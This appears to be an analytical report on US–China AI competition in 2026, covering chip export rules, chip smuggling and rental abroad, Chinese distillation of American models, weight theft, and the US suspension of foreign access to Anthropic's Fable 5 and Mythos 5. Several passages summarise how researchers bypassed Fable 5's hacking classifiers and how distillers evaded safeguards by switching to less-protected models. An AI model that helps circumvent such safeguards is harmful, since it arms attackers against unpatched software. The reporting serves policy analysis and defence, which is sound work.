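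China also obtained chips directly from the factory. In 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart an AI processor from the Chinese electronics company Huawei and found that TSMC had made part of it. Huawei had been under American restrictions for years and had apparently ordered through other firms, and TSMC's checks on its customers had not stopped the orders. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, citing government officials, wrote in 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million of these dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing.

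### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese developer could generally rent restricted chips in a country such as Malaysia without breaking American rules, as long as the chips' owner was not Chinese.

Computing power abroad supported some of China's strongest models. The Information reported that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive in developing Moonshot's Kimi K3, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026). The New York Times found that the company Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in Johor, Malaysia, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

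Renting had begun to get harder before the government acted. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reported on 9 November that Nvidia was imposing a 51 per cent non-Chinese quota on its cloud partners. The black-market price of a rack of its B300 chips had meanwhile risen to $2.8 million. The increase suggests that smugglers could not meet demand, but it could reflect either lower supply or higher demand.

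### The rule of November 2026

The new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre abroad if the exporter knows that the centre will supply "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, of which China is by far the most important. The requirement also applies if the company's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places. The rule formally restricts the chips and what their owners may use them for, although some reports describe it as treating remote access itself as an export.

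The threshold is a combined TPP of 12 million, which KIberblick converts to about 750 H100s or 330 B200s. It applies to all of a data centre's covered customers together, and to several data centres if their operator has linked them to work as one. An operator that starts serving such customers after buying its chips also needs a licence. Operators already serving them above the threshold must get one by 17 February 2027 or "face future export restrictions".

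A second part of the rule requires licences for all advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the bureau considers especially likely to let chips through to China. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports. The bureau says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may restrict US imports from them or their access to chips.

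The rule also addresses earlier failures in two ways. It gives chip factories and packaging firms fewer ways to show that a customer's advanced design is not a restricted AI chip, which should make a case like Huawei's harder to repeat. It also formally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule, including its category for model weights.

The bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026), that they had never before seen the bureau issue a rule that others had written. The outside authorship matters for enforcement because the bureau has to apply the rule. China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures,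 according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

### What the rule leaves open

Renting 750 H100s is not enough to train a frontier model, because at typical efficiency they would take more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. But they could repeat the final training run of DeepSeek's V3, which took 2.8 million chip-hours, in about five months. The threshold therefore blocks large training runs but allows small models and experiments.

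Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider submitting comments on the rule's threshold and on how it adds sites together. A developer could rent just under 750 H100s at each of many unconnected data centres. It could hardly train one large model that way, because the chips in a training run must constantly exchange results, but it could run a finished model for customers, since each request needs only a few chips. *SemiAnalysis* (2026), AIAIAI.FYI's summary of that firm's research, reports that Chinese developers may train their models at home and run them overseas.

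The exemption for commercial recommendation systems, which choose what shoppers and social media users see, creates another difficulty. The same chips can train a recommendation system or a language model, and a data centre operator may not be able to tell which one a customer is training. Vaynman and Volpe describe the same problem in arms control.

The licence requirement also depends on what the exporter knows about the data centre's customers, so a subsidiary that hid its Chinese ownership could still rent chips until someone traced the owner. The rule requires thorough checks on direct and indirect ownership, but thousands of resellers and operators would have to carry them out. Because the licence requirement applies to chips sent or transferred abroad, it does not appear to cover a Chinese company that rents from a data centre inside the United States. Nanos and colleagues expect more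 legislation, including the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would extend export controls to remote access.

Licences are also available in principle, since the bureau will decide each application on its merits. The rule's strictness will depend on those decisions, which can change quickly, as they did for the H20.

Even so, the market reacted at once. SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of cloud business that companies had delayed or cancelled by early December, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The Business Times reports that Asian data centres have approached American customers to replace Chinese ones. It also reports that the rental price of a B300 chip fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November. This 7 per cent fall is consistent with Chinese customers leaving, but it could have other causes.

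### Chinese and American computing power

China's own production is still small. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, though some analysts thought this estimate too low. In December 2025 Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations projected that Huawei's output, measured by total computing power, would equal about 5 per cent of Nvidia's in 2025, 4 per cent in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. The share falls because Nvidia's chips improve faster and TSMC can make far more of them. McGuire argues for strict controls, and his later figures are forecasts, but even if Huawei's output were several times his estimates, it would still be far below Nvidia's.

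If Kessler and SemiAnalysis are both roughly right, smuggled chips have given China several times as much computing power as Huawei produced in 2025. Even after four years of controls, access to American chips would still matter more to China than its own chip factories.

Huawei partly compensates for its weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 processors and has more computing power than Nvidia's 72-chip rack of the same period, but uses about four times as much electricity. China can build power stations quickly, so electricity is less of a constraint than the supply of advanced processors and high-bandwidth memory, which the United States restricted in December 2024.

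The controls have delayed lawful Chinese purchases by years. American developers could buy the H100 from late 2022, but Chinese developers had no prospect of lawfully importing a chip with the same computing power and link speed until January 2026. Chinese models have lagged American ones by months, because Chinese developers found other ways to get chips and used them efficiently. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips.

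### Reported delays at Chinese developers

In late November 2026, several reports said Chinese developers were falling behind schedule. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access* attributed their difficulties to the new chip rule and American companies' crackdown on distillation. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but had not finished training it. The Business Times, which carried the story, says Z.ai hoped to release it by the end of the year but that the chip rule could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

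Moonshot expects to take a year or more between major models, up from six months, if it loses all its computing power abroad. KIberblick infers that Moonshot's next major model, Kimi K4, would in that case arrive in mid-2027. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts the possible lag behind competitors at up to nine months.

These reports do not yet show that the chip rule has delayed anything. GLM-5.5 was late when the rule had been in force for only a week, and one of the sources blamed the earlier delay partly on better defences against distillation. The longer delays are forecasts by anonymous insiders, and Chinese companies might exaggerate the rule's effects to get it relaxed or to win more help from Beijing. Z.ai also released GLM-5.4, a smaller model with 750 billion parameters, on 23 November. The company says a new design lets the model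 match others three or four times as large. If so, better engineering could make up for some of the lost chips.

### Self-sufficiency or weak enforcement

Graylin and Rosenwasser call the chip controls "a cautionary tale, not a template". They argue that the gap between Chinese and American models narrowed during three years of tightening restrictions, and that the restrictions may have pushed China to develop cheaper models and its own chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure in May 2025 and said that his company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 to 50 per cent. Huang had billions of dollars of sales at stake, but Nvidia did lose market share, and some of the lost sales went to Huawei.

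However, China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, and set up a national investment fund for it in 2014. The controls may have contributed mainly by giving private companies a reason to buy domestic chips. Chinese developers preferred Nvidia's chips and software, and Beijing had found it hard to make them buy inferior domestic ones. Once Washington could cut off supplies at any time, buying from Huawei became a sensible precaution. Beijing has tried to preserve that effect by discouraging purchases of Nvidia's H200 after Washington relaxed its ban.

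Supporters reply that the controls have never been properly enforced. The gap narrowed while Chinese developers were lawfully buying H800s, renting the newest chips in Southeast Asia and running perhaps a million smuggled ones, so it is weak evidence of what controls would do if those routes were closed. The cancelled contracts and Moonshot's forecast suggest that losing rented chips would hurt Chinese developers. But supporters can explain any failure by blaming lax enforcement. The new rule offers a fairer test. If the bureau enforces it and Chinese developers still release comparable models every six months in 2027, lax enforcement will no longer be a convincing explanation.

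Strict enforcement of chip export controls could leave Chinese developers short of computing power for some years while giving Chinese chipmakers guaranteed customers. How long the shortage lasts depends largely on lithography. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine with the help of former ASML engineers. The machine had not yet produced working chips. The government's target was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

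## Copying closed models through their outputs, and stealing their weights

A developer that is short of chips can save computation by training its model on a stronger model's answers. OpenAI and Anthropic try to prevent this by refusing Chinese customers. OpenAI began blocking API requests from China in July 2024. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) explains that Anthropic, citing national security, does not sell to companies in China or their subsidiaries abroad. In September 2025 Anthropic extended the ban to any company with majority owners in a country it does not serve. Chinese developers bought access anyway, through resellers and false accounts. Three US agencies say large-scale copying began in late 2024, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*.

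### How distillation works

Distillation trains a weaker model, the student, using the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. The student's developer collects questions that require the ability it wants the student to learn, such as fixing bugs in code. It puts them to the teacher, checks the answers, for instance by running the code, and trains the student on the good ones. For each word of a saved answer, the student assigns a probability p to the word the teacher chose. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the total of −log p, which gradually makes the student more likely to answer as the teacher would. A teacher can also grade the student's own attempts, so that the student learns by trial and error.

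Developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is about copying a model without its owner's permission. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) distinguishes such copying from authorised use. The paper comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by American developers.

### What a student learns

A model can acquire much of another model's reasoning ability by training on its outputs. In January 2025 DeepSeek published models trained on about 800,000 examples, mostly produced with its own R1 model. One of them, with 32 billion parameters, solved 73 per cent of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition, close to R1's 80 per cent. A model of the same size that DeepSeek trained by trial and error instead solved 47 per cent.

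Muennighoff and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, trained a student model on only 1,000 questions with worked reasoning from one of Google's Gemini models. After 26 minutes of training on 16 H100 chips, the student solved 15 of the competition's 30 problems, up from 8. A thousand examples can't contain much mathematics, so they probably taught the student to use what it had already learned from a far larger body of text.

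*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) found that models trained on ChatGPT's outputs copied its style well enough to impress human raters but gained little factual accuracy. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (Li et al., 2025) found that models with up to 3 billion parameters often learned more from short, simple examples than from a strong model's long reasoning.

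Anthropic wrote in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that safeguards against misuse do not carry over when a model is copied through its outputs. It added that the copy can gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even from exchanges that contain little about either subject, because general reasoning helps with both. Anthropic based this on its own research and gave no figures.

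Developers of closed models usually hide most of their models' reasoning, so customers see only the answers and actions. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) describes standard distillation as infeasible when the reasoning is hidden, and proposes ways to train a student model from the original model's actions. Hiding the reasoning makes copying harder, but the actions are still useful as training data.

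### The accusations

OpenAI began complaining about distillation in early 2025. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The same month, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, and Google documented similar attempts to copy Gemini, according to Just Security.

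In June Anthropic told US lawmakers that operators affiliated with Alibaba had used more than 25,000 accounts for 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks, as Uren (2026) recounts in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. Anthropic's September report named seven Chinese companies and gave totals for all of them except MiniMax and SenseTime.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
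|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | about 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | about 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | about 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | about 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | about 20,000 |

On an average day in July, DeepSeek held more than five times as many exchanges with Claude as Anthropic had attributed to it in total in February. Better detection may explain some of the increase.

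Not all of these exchanges became training data. Anthropic found that Alibaba also used Claude to help build its research systems, and that Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up answers it had already collected. Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers, and saved exchanges for training.

This practice also exposed Chinese and Russian secrets to an American company. One user, whom Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese army, uploaded surveillance records to what appeared to be Moonshot's Kimi model. Requests that DeepSeek passed on contained working passwords or keys for a Russian government database.

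On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory. It named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and described distillation as the "core" of Chinese companies' development strategy. The agencies thought Beijing tacitly encouraged distillation but did not direct it.

### Attribution and denials

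Anthropic attributed the February campaigns by comparing network addresses, account details and technical infrastructure. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors. Anthropic traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. MiniMax's activity was consistent with its published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during the MiniMax campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

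Outsiders can't check most of this because they don't have the account records, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. OpenAI, Google and the US agencies have reported similar activity, which makes the general charge credible, although the agencies may have relied partly on the developers' evidence.

Some of the details are less certain. The agencies say Moonshot used 18 American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5, to train Kimi K2 and Kimi K3. Fable 5 came out in June and government testers were already trying K3 in July, so Fable's answers could have influenced only the last stage of K3's training. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained K3 on OpenAI's outputs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*.

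China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), but it spent much of its reply defending distillation as a common and neutral technique. It also said that American companies distil Chinese models. The comparison omits the fact that many Chinese developers publish their weights for others to use, while OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to train competing models on their outputs.

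DeepSeek issued a more specific denial in 2025, when the journal Nature reviewed its paper on R1. The company said R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, although the web pages used to train its base model might include some of those models' output. The US agencies say DeepSeek did use American models to produce training data for R1.

American developers also face accusations of copying. Fortune (2026) set Anthropic's complaint against its own $1.5 billion settlement with authors over pirated books.

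### The countermeasures of 2026

Anthropic now blocks requests that its systems identify as large-scale copying, and tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation so it can act against them together. It can demand proof of identity from suspicious customers. Claude also summarises its internal reasoning before it responds, which makes saved exchanges less useful for training. Anthropic shares technical evidence with other developers and cloud providers.

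The US government did less. In April the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, promised to share intelligence with developers and help them build defences, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Uren notes that the government committed only to "explore" ways of holding foreign companies accountable. In June it was preparing to add more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist, but it held back to avoid raising tensions with Beijing.

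These measures did not stop copying in the first half of the year. When Anthropic banned one group of Alibaba's accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another. Uren writes that Chinese users could buy access to Claude at 70 to 90 per cent below the official price, partly because resellers also sold records of their customers' exchanges. Much of the demand came from students, programmers and other ordinary users, so the market would probably survive even if AI developers stopped buying.

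Later defences seem to have worked better. Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking abilities but gave up after Anthropic's safeguards got in the way. Its employees switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American developer's leading model, which they considered less well protected. According to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, a person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters in November that safeguards had slowed the company's work, as they reportedly had Zhipu's on GLM-5.5. The person also said that Moonshot had begun distilling models from Google and Meta.

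Zhipu and Moonshot both responded by turning to other American models. One developer's defences can therefore protect its own model while a rival still gets similar abilities from another developer's. To prevent that, the American developers would need something like a supplier regime among themselves.

### How much Chinese progress comes from copying

Anthropic claims that Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes copying as one of several ways Chinese developers try to overcome their shortage of computing power. Kratsios argued that models built by copying may prove unreliable as defences improve.

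Copied answers are a small part of what a model learns from. If each of Moonshot's 23 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), they would total 46 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion, more than 300 times as many. No developer could build a frontier model from copied answers alone. But a thousand examples nearly doubled a score in the s1 experiment, which suggests that quantity is a poor measure of the value of copied answers.

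Chinese developers also do their own research. DeepSeek has published ways to reduce the memory a model needs and the computing resources required for training by trial and error, and developers elsewhere have adopted them.

The most useful estimate comes second-hand, from The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). It reports that researchers at DeepSeek estimated in October that they were about three to six months behind the best American models, and that the gap could grow to nine months without distillation. On those figures, copying saves DeepSeek a substantial three to six months, and fully effective bans would keep it about nine months behind. But a company that could stay that close to the frontier without copying must be doing a great deal of its own research, which is hard to reconcile with the agencies' claim that distillation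 is the core of its strategy.

The restrictions on renting chips abroad took effect just as the defences against distillation were starting to slow Chinese developers, so it will be hard to tell from releases in 2027 which of the two caused any further delay.

### Theft of weights

Distillation takes many questions and produces a partial copy. Someone who steals a model's weights gets all of its abilities at once, including those its safeguards normally keep from users. The thief can run the model unobserved, retrain it, or distill it into other models with no limit on the number of questions.

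The size of model weights makes them somewhat easier to protect, because a developer can limit how fast data leaves the machines that hold them. Weights as large as those of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, about 2.8 terabytes, would take six hours to send at one gigabit per second but 26 days at a hundredth of that speed. A strict limit need not inconvenience customers, because ordinary answers are much smaller. At 8 kilobytes each, 350 million of them would equal the weights. Anthropic introduced limits of this kind in 2025.

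Nevo and colleagues (2024), in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, define five levels of security by the strongest attack that each should withstand.

| Security level | Attackers it should stop | Approximate scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
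| 4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, one year, $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

A developer needs level 4 to withstand an ordinary operation by a rival's intelligence service, and level 5 if the rival makes the theft a top priority. In 2024, Nevo and colleagues thought level 5 was out of reach and would take years of work and help from national security agencies. To reach it, a developer would have to isolate the weights from other networks, guard against tampering in the hardware supply chain and give very few people access.

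In 2025, developers described lower levels of protection. When Anthropic strengthened its security for Claude Opus 4 in May, it aimed to stop criminals and most other non-state attackers, but did not claim to stop the most capable states or sophisticated insiders. That is roughly RAND's level 3 without full protection against insiders. In its safety framework, Google DeepMind recommended level 2 for models that could give serious help with cyberattacks and level 4 for models that could fully automate AI research. These recommendations were for future models, and Google did not claim to have reached level 4.

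The best-documented leaks of weights came from people who had permission to use them. In March 2023 someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online, about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. In January 2024 an employee at a customer of the French developer Mistral leaked a compressed copy of an older Mistral model. Both leaks were public from the start, but the public learned of a 2023 breach at OpenAI only in July 2024. In that breach, a hacker entered the company's internal discussion forum and took details of its technology but did not reach the systems that held its models.

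No state is known to have been behind any of these incidents. But a state that stole weights would have good reason to keep quiet, so the public record is a poor guide to how often states do this.

### Secrets that employees take with them

An employee can also pass on the knowledge needed to build a model, much as Klaus Fuchs passed on the design of the plutonium bomb. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than a thousand confidential files between May 2022 and April 2023. The files described the chips and software that Google uses to link thousands of processors for training large models. While still at Google, Ding founded an AI company in China and had secret ties to another.

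Google discovered the copying in December 2023, about 19 months after it began. The Justice Department indicted Ding in 2024, and a jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. The conviction may deter others, but it can't recover what he copied. The files did not contain a finished model, and a company that obtained them would still have needed engineers and many chips to use them.

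Engineers also lawfully take much know-how with them when they change jobs. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based, generally does not enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. Employees are not allowed to take confidential files, but they can use the skills they have gained.

### Selling a model to the world but not to a rival

A developer can keep its model's weights secret and still serve its customers, but it can't withhold the model's answers, because those are what it sells. The detailed, correct answers that customers want are also the most useful for training another model. The developer can block a rival's accounts, but the rival may still copy the model's abilities through any customer who resells access or saved exchanges.

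Uren argues that the short-lived US controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June would probably have prevented Chinese distillation, but only by keeping nearly everyone from using the models. Anthropic reported no attempts to copy Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it did not offer to the general public. That fits Uren's argument, though Anthropic could have missed some attempts. But a developer that keeps its best model from most customers loses revenue it could spend on training the next one.

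## The American suspension of foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, from most customers because of the model's hacking ability. It gave selected organisations access so that they could repair their software first. In June the US government went further and ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The government lifted the order after 18 days.

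### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had independently found critical flaws in every major operating system and web browser. An attacker with the model could have used such flaws before anyone repaired them. Anthropic therefore limited access to partners in the Project Glasswing programme, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

Outsiders disagreed about how much of this was marketing. RUSI notes that some saw the restricted release as a publicity stunt, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. British and American government tests that July support the worry about models of this class. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the strongest closed models exploited about half of the 41 browser flaws tested to run code of the attacker's choice.

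On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Fable 5 went on general sale with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and block those that look like hacking. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests too, so that someone who got slightly past them would still be far from anything dangerous. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release (iTnews, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*).

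### From the order to the return

Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before letting any foreign national use either model, anywhere in the world. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's employees, as well as those abroad. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models.

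Anthropic already refused customers in China, but blocking access by country would not have satisfied an order based on nationality. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic tested other models on the same tasks. Three weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same flaws, and all eight models tested could write the same exploit code. If those tests are right, Chinese military intelligence had little need for Fable 5 to do what the researchers had shown.

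The administration said instead that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously to Amazon's concerns, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The two sides were already fighting in court because the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic after the company refused to let the armed forces use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. More than 80 security executives and experts backed Anthropic in an open letter. Their support makes Anthropic's account of the flaw more credible, but it does not show why the government acted.

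On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026) reports that more than 100 companies and institutions regained access. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June.

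| Period in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | The public in countries Anthropic serves | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 to 26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 to 30 June | No customers | Approved American organisations, including their foreign staff |
| From 1 July | The public again | Approved American organisations, with access for other partners under discussion |

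In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases but interrupts ordinary programming work more often. It also promised the government earlier access to new models, prompt reports of serious bypasses and computing power for joint research.

### Whether using a model is an export

American export law covers goods, software and technology sent abroad. It also covers "deemed exports", in which someone in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner. In both cases the foreigner receives the controlled item, whereas a customer of a hosted model receives only answers to questions, and the weights and code stay in the data centre.

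For this reason the Commerce Department had not generally treated the use of hosted software as an export. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which companies had relied on since. The department's short-lived 2025 control on model weights did not cover use either. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would be largely unnecessary if the department already had the power to control remote access.

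Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the department tell one company, in confidence, that a particular transaction now needs a licence. Most export rules, by contrast, are public and apply to every exporter. The letter can take effect at once, without public consultation. The regulation Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence users in a defined set of countries. Mayer Brown finds no precedent for using it to require a licence for every foreigner in every country.

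He also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies. In a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of the House of Representatives asked whether the department had followed the consultation and public notice process that the law requires. They also asked whether officials had tested other companies' models against the same standard.

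The government could argue that access to a model amounts to release because customers can copy some of its abilities by collecting its answers, a practice called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* replies that the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as a deemed export, even though engineers can work backwards from the program to its source code. The millions of exchanges that Anthropic has attributed to Chinese developers suggest that distillation is much more practical than that comparison implies. The government's argument is therefore stronger as a reason for Congress to change the law than as a reading of the existing rules.

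Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested that a model's answer might itself be controlled technology if it contained information needed to build a controlled item. But this theory would apply only to particular answers, whereas Lutnick restricted whole models and named no such items. Sanctions law covers some cloud services, but it exempts "informational materials", which might include a model's answers.

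No court has settled the question. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The Bernstein case over encryption also ended without a final ruling after the government relaxed its rules. The department could therefore send another letter, and its recipient would again have to comply before challenging it.

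### GPT-5.6 and the rules that apply now

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to the public on 26 June. At the government's request, it gave the model only to a small group of partners and told officials who they were. OpenAI had received no formal order, but it knew that the government had suspended foreign access to Anthropic's models two weeks earlier. The administration approved a general release on 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

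The only standing procedure comes from an executive order that President Trump issued on 2 June. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency were to write a classified test of hacking ability, which determines whether a new system is a "covered frontier model". The developer of a covered model may then give the government access for up to 30 days before other partners receive it. Participation is voluntary, and Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the order disclaims any intention to create a licensing system.

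The administration completed the framework in August but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, says the framework is in effect a licensing system, which a president could use to favour friendly companies or punish hostile ones. The 12-day delay of GPT-5.6 fits that description, although it is mild for a licensing system. Rozenshtein called the June letter "standardless". Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe models, but wants a law with clear, public criteria.

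By December, no published American rule generally required a licence for foreigners to use an American model. The November chip rule, which removed the unenforced control on weights, was legally more cautious than Lutnick's letter because it restricts exported chips rather than access to models.

### Allies and competitors

Woodward and Rogoyski point out that businesses and governments in allied countries lost Fable 5 without warning and had no contractual remedy. The timing was awkward for Anthropic, which had widened access to Mythos on 2 June, partly to win over European organisations. The partners Lutnick approved on 26 June were American. Four days later, Anthropic and the US government were still discussing access for its foreign partners.

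President Emmanuel Macron met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at the G7 summit in France that month. European leaders also met President Trump and several AI companies there, but RUSI reports that they did not discuss the order and reached no firm conclusion. Around the same time, the European Commission announced measures for technological sovereignty, and a group of companies including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK said it would design Britain's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model".

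Competitors reacted faster. On 13 June the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which customers could download and run on their own machines. The next day Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model based on Alibaba's Qwen. The Japanese company Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra as free from the risk of export controls. Graylin and Rosenwasser consider all three announcements responses to the American order. Z.ai can't have trained a model overnight, so the order could have influenced only when it released the model and how it sold it.

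Graylin and Rosenwasser also argue that a ban on foreign nationals bars most American AI engineers from using their own companies' models, since up to 70 per cent of technical staff at the leading developers are foreign-born. This overstates the effect, because the ban exempted immigrants who had become citizens or permanent residents. It still covered enough of Anthropic's staff that Lutnick exempted them in his second letter.

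### The comparison with GPS

Woodward and Rogoyski compare American power over AI models with the power to degrade GPS. The United States used that power until 2000, and it encouraged Europe and China to build their own systems, Galileo and BeiDou. Both took many years. Galileo began offering services in 2016, and BeiDou reached global coverage in 2020.

Customers can leave an AI supplier much faster than users could have left GPS in 2000. A company that loses access to one model can often connect its software to another within days, because other suppliers already exist. In 2000 the only other global satellite navigation system was Russia's, and it was in poor repair.

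Keeping up with the leader is harder in AI than in satellite navigation. A satellite system as accurate as GPS remains useful for decades, whereas a frontier model falls behind within months. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of leading models grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year. Europe could pay for Galileo once and then maintain it, but a European rival to Claude would need a larger investment for each generation. Most countries that want to avoid depending on Washington are therefore more likely to adopt someone else's open-weight model than to train their own frontier model.

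The United States also has a reason to restrict AI that it did not have with GPS. A rival can train a model on another model's answers, whereas it can't learn to build a navigation satellite by receiving its signal. However, GPS is a free government service, while Anthropic and OpenAI need revenue from customers to fund their next models. A long suspension would therefore weaken the companies whose lead gives Washington its power over access.

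### Whether the restrictions gave defenders time

The argument for denying access briefly is that defenders can repair flaws before attackers get a model that finds them. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview fits this argument fairly well. In government tests in July, three months after that release, the open-weight model Kimi K3 completed an attack on a simulated company network only once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times.

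The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would have got less help from them than these results suggest. Criminals relying on downloaded models still lagged behind. That delay helps only if defenders use it, and Woodward and Rogoyski warn that AI may already be finding flaws faster than organisations can fix them.

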